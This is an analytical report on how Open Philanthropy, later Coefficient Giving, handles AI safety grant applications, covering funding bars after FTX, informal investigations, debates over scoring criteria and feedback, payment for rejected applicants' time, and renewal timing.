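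They then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year. If its capital earned 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting sum each year would use it up in around 20 years, and spending about 5.5% would make it last around 50. They divided the ranked grants into tiers and looked at what it would have cost to fund everything down to each tier. As a result, Open Philanthropy would fund anything as good as a tier 4 grant, and tier 5 grants under certain conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and said it relied heavily on intuition.

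By dollar value, about 40% of the past 18 months' grantmaking would have reached tier 4 or better, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules. He emphasised that this didn't make the other 45% bad grants.

These percentages are hard to turn into an applicant's chances. One commenter counted 142 longtermist grants over the period, worth about $235 million, and found that the ten largest made up more than half of the money. Whether one or two very large grants passed could therefore change the percentage a lot, while dozens of small ones would barely affect it. Another commenter asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, which Karnofsky's post doesn't give. Karnofsky had also ranked some FTX-funded grants, but he left them out of the published percentages because he thought this made the figures easier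 to interpret. People who had applied through the emergency call couldn't tell from the percentages how projects like theirs had done.

Several heads of organisations offered to let Open Philanthropy publish the tiers of their past grants, and others wanted at least to be told them privately. One commenter, who works on starting new charities, argued that without clear examples it was hard to know which projects Open Philanthropy would support. Others worried that readers would treat the tiers as a ranking of organisations, when staff had ranked individual grants in a hurry. Both concerns seem reasonable, and telling each grantee its tier privately would have mostly addressed them.

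The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an obvious alternative to Open Philanthropy, became more selective at the same time. It estimated that 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022 would have failed the bar it adopted at the end of that year (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, so the fund wasn't a very independent second option.

### What came of the applications

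Open Philanthropy made grants through the emergency call, but the public figures are incomplete. It recommended a total of $753,162 to help some former Future Fund grantees carry out career transition plans. It recorded grants to organisations and many other recipients on separate pages without adding them up, so the size of the whole programme is unclear. Berger's review of 2022 lists the programme among the year's highlights but gives no amount.

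About five months after the call opened, a commenter on the announcement asked whether it had led to any grants, how many, and for how much money. Open Philanthropy staff had answered several earlier questions there but don't seem to have answered this one. They also don't seem to have published the number of applications, the share that succeeded or the typical wait, which would have shown whether Open Philanthropy kept to its six weeks. Applicants don't seem to have published their dates either.

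Some indirect evidence about speed comes from technical AI safety. The staff member who took on much of this work began making grants in the autumn of 2022 and spent the first few months full-time on applications from FTX grantees, largely academics who led research groups. The work tailed off in January. If most of the applications arrived in November, Open Philanthropy probably settled many of them within about two and a half months, and some much sooner. That is respectable for one new grantmaker with a sudden pile of proposals, but it is within the normal range for a grant.

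Other potential grantees waited longer as a result. In November and December, an outside researcher sent the same grantmaker a list of academics who seemed worth funding. The grantmaker was interested but had no time to approach them. By the spring the grantmaker still hadn't done so, but planned to speak to several of them in the second quarter of 2023. Looking back, the grantmaker thought Open Philanthropy should have contacted at least a few of them sooner, for example in February.

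## How informal are its dealings with applicants?

Applicants deal with the funder mostly by talking to one grant investigator. People whom staff approach directly may write nothing longer than a few pages, while those who answer an open call now fill in one or two forms before the conversation. This saves applicants a lot of writing, but they may not know what the investigator is looking for or how seriously to take a casual remark.

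### Calls, notes and check-ins

Open Philanthropy told grant-seekers that, unlike many large funders, it had no standard application and rarely asked for formal proposals. An investigation generally began with a one-hour call or meeting, which let the investigator quickly tell whether the project might fit. Later the investigator might ask for an informal description of a few pages. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this approach required a lot more discussion by email and phone.

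Investigators use these conversations to change proposals as well as judge them. Hazell (2026) described the options in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years on the funder's AI governance team. An investigator can ask for a budget that expands one part of the work and shrinks another, change the length of the grant, make its second half depend on milestones, or suggest a hire the applicant hadn't considered. Investigators also push people to ask for more, which is hard to do by marking a finished application.

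The investigator then has to persuade colleagues. Hazell points out that a grant may look obviously good to someone who has spent months on the subject but not to a chief executive with many other responsibilities. The applicant usually isn't involved at this stage, so a lot depends on how well the investigator understood the project. Apart Research, an AI safety group, wrote in 2025 that it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed "the opportunity to respond to their uncertainties".

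After the money arrives, calls mostly replace reports. Open Philanthropy originally expected to review every grant in depth and publish the results. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that it gave up this plan because it practises "hits-based giving", which means backing many long shots in the hope that a few succeed on a large scale. The failure of any one long shot is weak evidence of whether it was a good bet. Staff therefore settled on an informal call about every six months to ask what was working, what had gone wrong and what the grantee planned next.

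After a call, staff record anything that has raised or lowered their expectations of the grant as an "update". Less often, they record a "lesson" (a change in how they think they should give) or an "impact" (a major milestone that probably made the world better or worse). If a grant with an even chance of success fails, staff would normally record a bad update but no lesson.

These calls are informal, but Davis wrote that they played a central part in decisions about renewal. Some recipients must also write brief reports for legal reasons. Coefficient Giving says this typically applies to individuals, companies, lobbying grants and foreign organisations without US tax-exempt status, so even a student with a small personal grant may have to write one.

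### What the open calls added

The calls since 2025 have made the start of this process somewhat more formal. For AI governance, Coefficient Giving published six considerations. The first three were a plausible account of how the project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, evidence that the applicant could carry it out, and good strategic judgement, which included explaining one's reasoning openly and giving larger effects proportionately more weight. The other three were the project's risks, its cost-effectiveness and whether the grant was a suitable size. Staff judged the first form mainly on the first three.

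Some of the guidance was specific enough to help applicants improve their proposals. Coefficient Giving told researchers that it generally preferred them to work with an established institution, and that a clear audience and a realistic scope would help. It told organisations that it held requests for unrestricted money to a higher standard than requests for project money. But it gave the six considerations no weights, called the list non-exhaustive and said it evaluated applications "holistically", so applicants could not use the list to predict the result.

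Coefficient Giving also told applicants that familiarity with its general view of AI would probably improve their chances, and it suggested readings, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. For the technical call, it pointed newcomers to an explanation of why it had chosen its research areas, and put its requirements for each area on a separate page. This guidance helps people who don't already know a grantmaker.

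Applicants who got past the forms met an investigator and developed the proposal in conversation, much as an invited grantee would.

Short forms also leave applicants unsure how much to include. A prospective applicant to another of the funder's calls asked how much of the case had to fit into 2,000 characters, how much could wait, and whether to link to a longer budget and earlier work. Applicants who can't tell may cram everything in or leave out the point that would have persuaded a reviewer.

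Published criteria don't seem to have cleared up the wider confusion. In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, reported more and more misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's AI teams funded and why. He listed some corrections but didn't expect to have much time for replies. On its process page, Coefficient Giving recommends a guide that gives a closer account of how one team works, but the guide is about farm animal welfare, not AI.

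### When a remark sounds like an instruction

Open Philanthropy noticed early that informality could harm the people it talked to. Levine (2018), in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, describes the advice it was giving its staff. If staff told a grantee that some activity might be good, the grantee would occasionally return with a major proposal to do it, even when the grantee knew more about it and had good reasons to think it was a bad idea. People could also mistake casual interest for encouragement and plan extensively for something the funder had never seriously considered.

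Staff could reduce the first problem by saying that a comment was off the cuff and that they would defer to the grantee's judgement. To address the second, they had to get approval from decision-makers before expressing strong interest to anyone. Today's Strong Interest stage seems to have developed from this rule. It should spare people from drafting budgets for grants that no senior person wants to make, though applicants may experience it as another delay.

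Staff also sometimes hide their enthusiasm. Levine advised them to do this openly, by saying that they shouldn't comment on their own interest because they didn't want anyone to plan around the funder yet. An applicant who hears this learns very little about whether staff are interested. Applicants add to the confusion by asking for advice when they want money, and some take offence if staff ask which they want.

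A third difficulty is that people who hope for a grant seldom criticise the funder. Open Philanthropy ran anonymous surveys, sought out blunt people and asked grantees what they would complain about at the water cooler. One reader suggested small prizes for grantees who had changed the staff's minds, but a staff member thought these would take a fair amount of work to get right. Another reader wanted a liaison between funder and grantee. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy effectively was the liaison, and the next reply was that a funder can't also be the go-between. The objection was fair, since the people a grantee spoke to at Open Philanthropy would also recommend the next grant.

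Levine's account is good evidence that the problem exists, because organisations don't usually volunteer their own problems. But it is old and covers every cause the funder supported, and Levine says only that remarks "occasionally" distorted grantees' plans. Hazell's account is more recent and specifically about AI. Hazell wrote that a poorly worded email from a grantmaker can carry more weight than the grantmaker intends.

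There is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy deliberately pressed AI grantees to change their work. In a 2024 comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a longstanding critic reported a "sense" that the research organisation FAR AI was unhappy with such pressure. The critic believed that Open Philanthropy wanted FAR AI to do more to bring people into the field and less of the intellectual work it considered important. This account is second-hand, and the critic cited no document or named source and labelled the whole comment as partly speculative.

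Another commenter claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks to policymakers. The commenter didn't identify the efforts, and acknowledged that some of this gatekeeping might have prevented harm. Outsiders can't easily tell deliberate pressure from the accidental kind that Levine described, and a grantee worried about next year's budget may not be able to either.

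### Green-Lowe's case for scoring sheets

Jason Green-Lowe made the most detailed public argument against this informality in June 2025. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was closing for lack of money after Open Philanthropy and several other funders had turned it down. He therefore had a grievance, but he had also worked for five years at HomeBase, which ran annual grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties.

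HomeBase gave every application a score. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to two for helping them raise their incomes. Where staff couldn't count results, they described in detail what they wanted, and HomeBase averaged the points awarded by a panel of independent judges. It then published the scores in rank order. Federal law required the procedure, but Green-Lowe says people from churches, hospitals and private foundations considered it typical.

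He saw nothing similar in AI safety. Open Philanthropy's final email to his organisation contained no scores or benchmarks, and he couldn't tell how its published considerations had affected the decision. He wanted to know how many bills the funder thought his group should have influenced for $2 million, and how many congressional meetings it should have held. He wrote that if he had known in 2023 what the funders expected, he might have refused the work as impossible on that budget, or redirected the group towards what they wanted.

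Green-Lowe also argues that if grantmakers don't write down what they value and how much, nobody can check whether they are funding the best projects or just the ones they like. He suspected that grantmakers with research backgrounds were biased towards research over political advocacy. He looked up the AI grantmaking staff of five funders and found six people with experience at charities or foundations outside effective altruism, the movement most of these funders belong to, but none of that experience seemed to involve choosing grants.

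He thought grantmakers should be able to overrule scores if they wrote down why the scores were misleading in that case. He objected to the scoring used by one of his own examples, the foundation Ability Central, which awards five times as many points for having disabled people in an applicant's leadership as for showing that a project is needed. He argued that he could make this objection because the foundation had written down its priorities.

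Some of his examples support his proposal better than others. He linked to several foundations' scoring sheets, which are enough to disprove an LTFF manager's claim to him that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria. But the foundation staff he quoted recommended looser practices, which a funder could adopt without scoring anything. One described a forum where applicants could ask questions, and another, at the Gates Foundation, advised agreeing at the start on what a project should accomplish and on some reasonable goals to measure.

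### Would scores work for AI safety?

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that advocacy groups would game the scores. If meetings with Congress earned points, for example, groups might arrange hundreds of worthless meetings with minor staffers. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until the sheet reasonably approximated what it wanted. He pointed out that restaurants know what food inspectors will check, and the easiest way to pass is to have a clean kitchen. He thought a five-page sheet would be enough for a million-dollar grant, since cheating wouldn't be worth the trouble, but that a billion-dollar grant would need much more.

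This is a reasonable answer for ordinary grants, but a weaker one for the largest, such as the $160 million for Resolution, where a grantee would gain far more by tailoring its work to the scoring sheet. The restaurant comparison also works only if the inspector can see what matters. Somebody has to decide whether a meeting with a senator's aide went well, so each factor Green-Lowe adds to prevent gaming brings back some of the personal judgement he wanted to control. Several judges working from a written description would still be more consistent than a single investigator without one.

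Measurement is the harder problem, and Green-Lowe's own argument partly counts against him. He argued that AI governance grantmakers get almost no feedback, because the result they care about is whether a catastrophe happens, and by the time they know, it may be too late to learn from it. He therefore doubted that they had improved with practice, but the same lack of feedback means that whoever writes the scoring sheet must guess which activities deserve points. When a commenter challenged him, he conceded that he had spoken too loosely and that funders could measure progress with deliberate effort. He suggested counting meetings with politicians, favourable press coverage and edits to bills, weighted by importance.

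An LTFF manager had once proposed a common unit to Green-Lowe, the "micro-doom", meaning a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowers the risk by 0.01% would earn 100 micro-dooms, and a funder could compare a lobbying group with a laboratory by dividing each one's score by its cost. By 2025 the manager had given up on this, because they thought that correct estimates were very difficult and that best-guess qualitative judgement was the usual practice. Green-Lowe replied that grantmakers who can't estimate a project's benefit even to the nearest factor of ten don't know enough to choose between projects. He said they might as well fund every plausible project in the best category, which he believed was advocacy.

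People can often say which of two projects they would rather fund without putting a number on either, and Open Philanthropy ranked 18 months of grants this way after FTX collapsed. Such a ranking may be wrong, but it is some basis for choosing, though it gives applicants very little to plan around.

Scoring also works badly for some judgements. A guest manager at the LTFF wrote in 2022 that most rejections of relevant projects came from doubts about whether the applicant was right for the work, and Hazell lists judging people among a grantmaker's main skills. Green-Lowe wants funders to describe the experience they are looking for and give points for it, which could count against unproven founders. Hazell quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalling that its first $250,000 grant to the training programme that became MATS, in 2019, went to a side project run by students.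 The project had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It would probably have scored poorly on experience, but it is one success picked out afterwards, and the example leaves out students who got money and achieved nothing.

Green-Lowe put Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants at over $100 million a year and a typical foundation's overheads at 11% to 15% of its grants. He calculated that spending a twentieth of those overheads on criteria would provide about $600,000 a year, enough for a couple of full-time staff. That roughly matches his assumptions, which give $550,000 to $750,000 for every $100 million in grants.

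However, Coefficient Giving is short of staff time rather than money. At the rate it expects of new grantmakers, two people who spent a year writing scoring sheets instead of making grants might leave $60 million or more unspent, a hundred times Green-Lowe's budget. Scoring 500 proposals for half an hour each would also take one person about six weeks, and Hazell regularly saw promising proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody could evaluate them properly.

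Green-Lowe suggested hiring experienced staff from mainstream foundations to assess budgets and performance targets, with part-time advisers covering the technical questions. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post, Coefficient Giving's AI staff wrote that they routinely hired fewer people than planned. But those jobs call for people who can develop strategy and find founders in AI safety, so the shortfall doesn't show that specialists in running grant programmes would be hard to recruit. Clear criteria might also save some time by discouraging hopeless applications, though nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

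An easier remedy may be available for people who already have grants. Davis reported in 2018 that investigators made predictions when they recommended a grant and scored them when it came up for renewal. If they still do, they could show grantees the main predictions at the start. This would give grantees something to plan around without a scoring sheet for the whole programme. Some grantees might then work to the predictions and neglect better opportunities, so investigators would need to say that plans can change. Sharing the predictions would also fit the aim in Levine's advice of telling people their real chances and the criteria for decisions. It would not help rejected applicants, since investigators may never write predictions about them.

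## What are rejected applicants told?

Rejected applicants are usually told very little. The funder warns people who submit an initial form to its AI funding calls that it won't give most of them reasons if it rejects them. Organisations that have spent weeks or months in talks with staff sometimes get an explanation. The fullest public explanation is the email in which Open Philanthropy refused to fund the Center for AI Policy, Jason Green-Lowe's advocacy group. Green-Lowe published the whole email in June 2025.

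### The refusal of the Center for AI Policy

In the email, which is about 300 words long, the staff member first wrote that Open Philanthropy thought highly of the Center's work on policy development and appreciated its progress with policymakers and in communications. But the Center's "counterfactual impact", meaning how much better things would go with the Center than without it, didn't clear the funder's "especially high bar" for groups that register under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. Such groups can lobby far more than ordinary charities, but their donors get no tax deduction. The staff member wrote that this and "heightened sensitivities" made money for them scarce.

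The staff member gave two reasons. First, the field had improved, and there weren't enough donors for the several advocacy groups doing great work. Second, the Center's strengths and weaknesses were "an imperfect match for its activities". Staff thought it could develop detailed policy ideas and, to some extent, educate policymakers, and that it had built some grassroots support early on, but an ordinary charity could do all of that. They still doubted its political skills, and thought its lobbying record was better than they had first believed but too weak to justify a grant.

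Green-Lowe could have acted on parts of this. The clearest hint was that the Center should give up lobbying, become an ordinary charity and concentrate on writing and explaining policy. He could also have hired people with more political experience. But the staff member didn't say whether Open Philanthropy would fund the Center in a different form, and gave no example of a meeting the Center had handled badly or a bill it should have influenced. "Political aptitudes" might mean good contacts in Congress, a sense of when to compromise, or something else, and each would call for a different hire.

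The staff member wrote of a "continued sense" that the match was poor, so Open Philanthropy had presumably thought so for a while. Green-Lowe says none of the other messages he received from the funder was much more detailed. It isn't clear whether anyone had raised the doubts with him in a call, which would have given him months to answer them, or whether he learned of them only after the decision had gone against him.

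The six considerations that Open Philanthropy published for its AI governance call only partly explain the email. The lobbying record belongs under the applicant's track record. Political aptitude probably does too, since the published description covers signs of future promise as well as past results. Green-Lowe thought the "imperfect match" might refer to the theory of change or to cost-effectiveness. Because he found nothing in the email about strategic judgement, risks or scale, he concluded that staff hadn't consulted most of their own criteria. That doesn't follow, because people who write refusals tend to give only the deciding reasons, and the Center may have done well enough on the other criteria.

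A bigger gap is that the six considerations omit the shortage of donors for 501(c)(4) groups, which mattered a great deal in the email. Open Philanthropy did call the list incomplete, but a founder who relied on it wouldn't learn that choosing this legal form means meeting a higher standard for funding.

### Other refusals

Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had over 15 years' experience as a public advocate and wanted to start a communications project on AI safety. According to Green-Lowe, who spoke to him, he negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks, then got a refusal without any detailed explanation and didn't know what criteria the staff had used. This account is second-hand, and Green-Lowe was collecting evidence against the funder.

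People who apply by form may hear sooner. One applicant with 15 years' experience in technology policy attended a presentation where an Open Philanthropy recruiter encouraged people to apply for funding. The applicant researched the AI governance call at length and sent in an idea, which Open Philanthropy rejected less than 12 hours later. When the applicant asked on a public forum how to get some human guidance, a recruiter replied that the hiring team did not review proposals, and suggested talking to people further along in AI governance or going to career events.

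Open Philanthropy aimed to answer most first forms within a week, and it did so here. But a refusal after 12 hours suggests that a reader saw an obvious problem that the reply could perhaps have named in one sentence, such as a topic outside the call or a poor fit between the person and the project.

Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, recorded an episode of about 45 minutes on his application for Open Philanthropy's career transition funding before he sent it. A guest went through the proposal, personal statement, budget, CV and other answers, and Haimes also shared a copy of the application. Open Philanthropy turned it down. Haimes still recommends the episode to other applicants, but his notes give no reason for the rejection.

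Researchers who applied to the 2025 technical call seem to have published almost nothing about being turned down. Some applicants were told to "revise and resubmit", according to an Open Philanthropy page that Coefficient Giving still hosts. Even without further comment, a researcher can infer from this response that the idea is close enough to deserve more work.

### What the Center heard from other funders

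At least four other funders turned the Center down: Longview, the LTFF, the SFF and Macroscopic Ventures. Green-Lowe published or described what each one sent.

| Funder | What the Center received | Reasons | What it could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | An email after months of contact | High bar for lobbying groups, competition, doubts about political skill and lobbying record | Nothing stated |
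| Longview | An email after an investigation | More promising AI policy projects than its donors could fund | Try again, probably not before the end of the year |
| LTFF | A standard rejection in March 2024 | None, because of the volume of applications | Hope for feedback when staff had more time |
| SFF | Anonymous comments from several recommenders | Stronger competitors, and a belief that other groups had changed policy more | One round of follow-up questions |
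| Macroscopic | A few sentences | None, beyond having consulted advisers | Nothing stated |

Open Philanthropy's email was the most informative of the formal replies. Longview explained less but was more helpful about timing, because an organisation that knows it can't expect money before the end of the year can plan its layoffs. The SFF's arrangement, with comments from several people and a chance to question them, looks the fairest, but the comments had little substance. One recommender admitted not knowing Washington well and "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Others credited rival groups with bigger changes to policy but didn't name the changes.

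The LTFF's managers told Green-Lowe more in conversation than the fund did in writing. One, who had worked at the Center until February 2024, generally felt that political advocacy was unpromising. This manager repeatedly offered to write up the objections but never did. Another didn't know enough about the Center to have a view. A third worried that the Center was blurring the difference between unreliable AI products and AI that might kill everyone, and that it would give up honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles that plainly stated the Center's fear of extinction, but the manager didn't respond to them directly.

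That last objection was the most specific one Green-Lowe received, and he could answer it. But it was one manager's opinion, given a year after the decision, and may have had nothing to do with the refusal, which is a common problem with informal feedback. The LTFF also had a more official measure, its scores for the application. The manager in charge of an application scores it from −5 to +5, and the fund approves it if the average score passes a threshold, most recently 2.9. The Center's average would have shown whether it narrowly missed the threshold or fell far short.

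### The funder's position

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in his late 2024 post that a decision not to fund someone "says nothing about why we declined to fund them", and that most of the guesses he had heard about the reasons were wrong. He said the funder turned down the vast majority of opportunities it came across. Very often, staff thought the work was good but weren't the right people to fund it or had other priorities that quarter.

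In October 2024, Open Philanthropy raised the bar for its governance call because the number of applications had overwhelmed its staff. It warned, on a page Coefficient Giving still hosts, that it would reject some proposals it would earlier have taken forward. Two applicants with equally good ideas could therefore have got different answers in September and November. Coefficient Giving also warns in *Career development and transition funding* that staff may turn down promising people who have found equivalent money elsewhere.

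Applicants guess at the reasons anyway, and some suspect bad motives. A commenter from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, accused Open Philanthropy of giving the group the "runaround" because it wanted the AI company Anthropic to win. The commenter offered no evidence, and Muehlhauser had publicly called the safety precautions of leading AI companies inadequate. Someone else in the same discussion pointed out that a rejection could mean anything from strong opposition to a project to a judgment that it fell just below the bar. Other suspicions were about unstated limits on funding, which were a bigger issue after 2024.

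Muehlhauser's point is a good reason not to read too much into a refusal, but also a reason to explain more refusals. If most guesses about why an application was refused are wrong, the applicants making them are changing their plans for bad reasons. He had already named the main categories: the wrong funder, the wrong quarter, or a project that isn't strong enough. From the category alone, an applicant would know whether to look elsewhere, wait or rethink the project.

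The funder promises less than this in its published calls. Open Philanthropy didn't plan to comment on most expressions of interest in either the governance call or its 2025 call for better tests of AI capabilities. In a call for AI tools that help people understand things and make good decisions, which closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving said it would rarely give feedback on rejected proposals. Applicants for career funding can expect a reply, usually within six weeks, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether it will explain a rejection.

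### The case against detailed feedback

Linchuan Zhang, a grantmaker at the LTFF, made the argument against giving feedback that people in the field cite most often. Zhang wrote that a few quick remarks rarely improve someone's plans and can do harm, because applicants give too much weight to the opinions of a possible funder. Helping properly takes close attention and several follow-up calls, Zhang argued, and even then a rejected project seldom becomes excellent. Grantmakers could use that time to make more grants or make them sooner. Zhang once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant, was talked out of sending it, and later thought this was probably right.

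Honest feedback can also hurt. One person who had read grant applications said that most were closer to making no sense than to needing one more improvement. Another commenter pointed out that grantmakers can't mention obvious fixes without raising false hope, since the project would usually still fail for other reasons. Doubts about the applicant, which Zhang thinks are probably the most common reason for rejection, are hard to express kindly in an email.

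Giving reasons can also lead to disputes. Of the five funders, Open Philanthropy gave the Center the most reasons, and Green-Lowe publicly challenged them almost phrase by phrase. A cautious funder might conclude that form letters are safer, although Green-Lowe also criticised the funders that sent him form letters.

### The case for it

The founder of an effective altruism group in Romania complained that a fund other than Open Philanthropy gave no feedback by default and a single sentence on request. People in the movement tell each other to apply when in doubt, and the founder argued that this causes resentment when funders won't explain rejections or publish the odds of success. Open Philanthropy gave similar encouragement in its 2025 technical call. A commenter on the founder's post had the impression that AI safety researchers who already had funding typically spent lunch venting about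 how confusing Open Philanthropy's funding policy was.

A reply to Zhang addressed the argument about time more directly. Its writer argued that feedback is useful even if it doesn't dramatically change an applicant's plans, because it adds to what they know and comes from someone who has read the proposal more carefully than most people ever will. Academics value referees' reports for this reason, even when the journal rejects the paper. The writer also wanted funders to publish some of these exchanges, because nobody is sure yet which approaches to AI safety work.

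The usual alternative is to ask friends and colleagues, as Open Philanthropy's recruiter suggested. This works for people who know someone familiar with how grantmakers think. Most don't, as another commenter said, and the Romanian founder evidently didn't either, despite running a national group. An unpaid adviser also has to read the application from scratch and knows less about the funder's current priorities than the person who just rejected it.

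### What finalists and other applicants could reasonably expect

Zhang's argument is mostly about the number of applicants. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to move $30 million in the first year, or about $15,000 per working hour. If a call attracts 500 proposals, explaining each refusal for ten minutes would take 83 hours, enough to delay roughly $1.25 million in grants. That figure probably overstates the loss, because delayed money isn't lost and the explanations could replace the grantmaker's least useful hours, which are worth less than average. But grantmakers are scarce. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, donors hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field, and most of it is held up because there are so few advisers.

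Feedback is easier to justify for finalists. Spending an hour on it for each of 20 organisations that reached an investigation would delay about $300,000 in grants. Most of the work is already done, because the investigator has read the material, talked to the applicant and formed a view. Careless remarks are also less likely to do harm, since the investigator has had weeks to understand the project. Finalists have put in far more time than other applicants, around 20 hours in a typical investigation by Coefficient Giving's current estimate. Even Zhang ranked feedback for the most promising applicants above feedback for everyone.

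Disputes are the one drawback that grows at this stage, because finalists know more and have more to lose. An investigator may also have reasons that can't go in an email, such as a donor's private preference. Green-Lowe accepted that funders could leave out such reasons and share the rest.

Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian government's aid department, invites only some applicants to send a full proposal, and those it then rejects may ask for detailed feedback, according to its *How we assess your proposal*. The AI calls use the same two steps, so Coefficient Giving could adopt this rule without changing its forms. Applicants who would rather not know why they were rejected could choose not to ask.

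For everyone else, cheaper measures might help:

- One applicant recalled that the SFF had said, in effect, that the project wasn't among the best of those it rejected and so wouldn't get detailed comments. This cost the SFF nothing, because it ranks applications anyway. The applicant gave up the project in that form and thought this was the right decision.
- David Kristoffersson suggested that funders record a score or a simple yes or no for each reason an application does well or badly, and publish the statistics. Applicants would learn the commonest weaknesses, though not their own.
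- Publishing success rates is easier still. Zhang reported that in 2023 the LTFF received about 911 applications and funded 196, or 22%. Someone who was thinking of applying had expected a rate ten times lower. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to publish an equivalent figure for its AI calls.
- *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, offers two template letters that direct rejected people to other opportunities. It concerns training programmes, which turn away hundreds of people at a time, but career funding attracts similar applicants.

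None of this would satisfy someone in Green-Lowe's position, but it would have helped the technology policy applicant, who could at least have learned whether to apply again.

Open Philanthropy said its capacity-building team may send applicants written questions or arrange a call while evaluating a proposal. Applicants sometimes get unintended feedback this way, because the questions show what worries the staff. An applicant who keeps them has some idea of what to fix, even if the refusal is one line long.

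### Payment for refused applicants' time

Open Philanthropy could also pay rejected applicants for their time. Under its *Grant investigation policy* as of 2024, if staff had asked for a significant amount of a possible grantee's time and then decided against a grant, they would generally recommend paying up to $2,500 for the first 2 to 10 hours and up to $250 for each hour after that. They counted only the time they thought the applicant had reasonably spent.

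The first band matches the 2 to 10 hours that Open Philanthropy then estimated for a typical investigation, so an ordinary rejected finalist could have received up to $2,500. At today's estimate of 20 hours, the same formula gives up to $5,000. This is generous for an individual or a tiny group, but it would have made little difference to the Center, which had a budget of about $2 million.

Applicants could not count on this payment. Only "some of our teams" had the policy, and Open Philanthropy didn't name them or say whether they included the AI teams. It decided case by case whether the policy applied. As with its grants, it could only recommend the payment, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation made the final decision.

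It is unclear whether the policy is still in effect. Coefficient Giving's current description of its process doesn't mention it, but neither did Open Philanthropy's earlier description, so the omission is weak evidence that the policy ended. The capacity-building team's answers to applicants don't mention it either. Green-Lowe describes months of sending information to Open Philanthropy and doesn't mention payment, and no rejected AI applicant seems to have reported being paid.

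Someone rejected after a first form almost certainly wouldn't qualify. Even someone who submitted a full proposal might not, because the policy seems meant for investigations, which involve calls and requests for documents. Open Philanthropy told people who were unsure to ask their grant investigator. Asking is easier at the start of an investigation than after the investigator has said no.

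## How certain can a grantee be of renewal?

Coefficient Giving doesn't promise to renew its grants. Staff investigate again before deciding whether to give a grantee more money. In 2025 and 2026, a few AI organisations won commitments of two or three years, worth tens of millions of dollars each. Some smaller grantees get money for one year or one project at a time, and have to start raising their next budget soon after they begin spending the current one.

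### What staff look at

Coefficient Giving doesn't explain what makes a grant "eligible for renewal". A renewal investigation focuses on progress since the last grant and the case for more funding, and is sometimes faster and simpler than the first investigation.

Besides scoring their earlier predictions, investigators try to answer the questions left open the first time and consider whether the strategy needs changing, as Davis described in 2018. Groups working on policy, advocacy or building up a field rarely had a clear success or failure within a single grant, and Open Philanthropy renewed several where nothing major had come up in check-ins. That should reassure an AI grantee without dramatic results, but it also means a lot depends on the investigator's judgement.

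A grantee that clearly missed its target could lose its funding. Protect the People, which helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, placed 58 farmers in 2016 against a target of 150, and Open Philanthropy did not renew its grant. Two of the farms later obtained 59 visas for Haitian workers anyway. Davis admitted that the funder might have stopped too early, or that the charity might already have done the essential work. AI safety groups seldom have results that are so easy to count, so they are less likely to lose funding this way, but they would also find it harder to prove that a refusal was a mistake.

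A grantee can also do everything it planned and still lose its funding because the bar has risen. After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky estimated that about 45% of recent longtermist grantmaking by value fell short of the new bar. Those grantees might not have been renewed even if their check-ins had gone well.

### The calendar of a one-year grant

Suppose a US nonprofit has a 12-month grant that ends on 31 December 2027. An ordinary grant to such an organisation takes 59 to 126 days from the start of the investigation to payment. For the renewal to be paid by 31 December, the investigator has to start by 2 November if the process is fast, or by 27 August if it is slow.

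Even with the August start to the investigation, a grantee has little time to react to a refusal. At the slow end, the decision would come on 9 December, three weeks before the money ran out. To give its staff two months' notice, an organisation would need the investigation to start by about 19 July, when the grant was less than seven months old and there had probably been only one check-in.

Asking for several years of funding at once would avoid applying for renewal every year, but it would make the first renewal harder to time. Complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months to investigate. If the investigation took six months, it would have to begin on 29 May, before the usual six-month check-in and with less than five months of work to judge.

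If nobody starts the renewal until 1 November, the money could arrive as late as 6 March 2028, and the organisation would need more than nine weeks of reserves. The 20 hours or so that a grantee spends on an investigation are a small part of the burden, because from the summer onwards a careful director can't offer anyone a job that lasts beyond December.

Renewals can be quicker than this, and some grants are longer. Coefficient Giving's AI governance call offered one or two years of funding, with renewal or expansion possible if the project did well. Grantees with two years of funding face the problem of renewal half as often as those with one.

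In its September 2026 statement, Coefficient Giving argued that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to expand, hire and make plans. The same reasoning supports early decisions on renewal, since a grantee can do much more with a renewal approved in September than with the same renewal approved in December. But staff would then have a few months' less evidence when deciding.

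### Apart Research

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons where people around the world try small AI safety projects, and it helps the most promising participants turn their work into published papers. Open Philanthropy first supported it with two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended another $161,280 for monthly hackathons, following its December 2022 support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*, which copies the funder's grant records.

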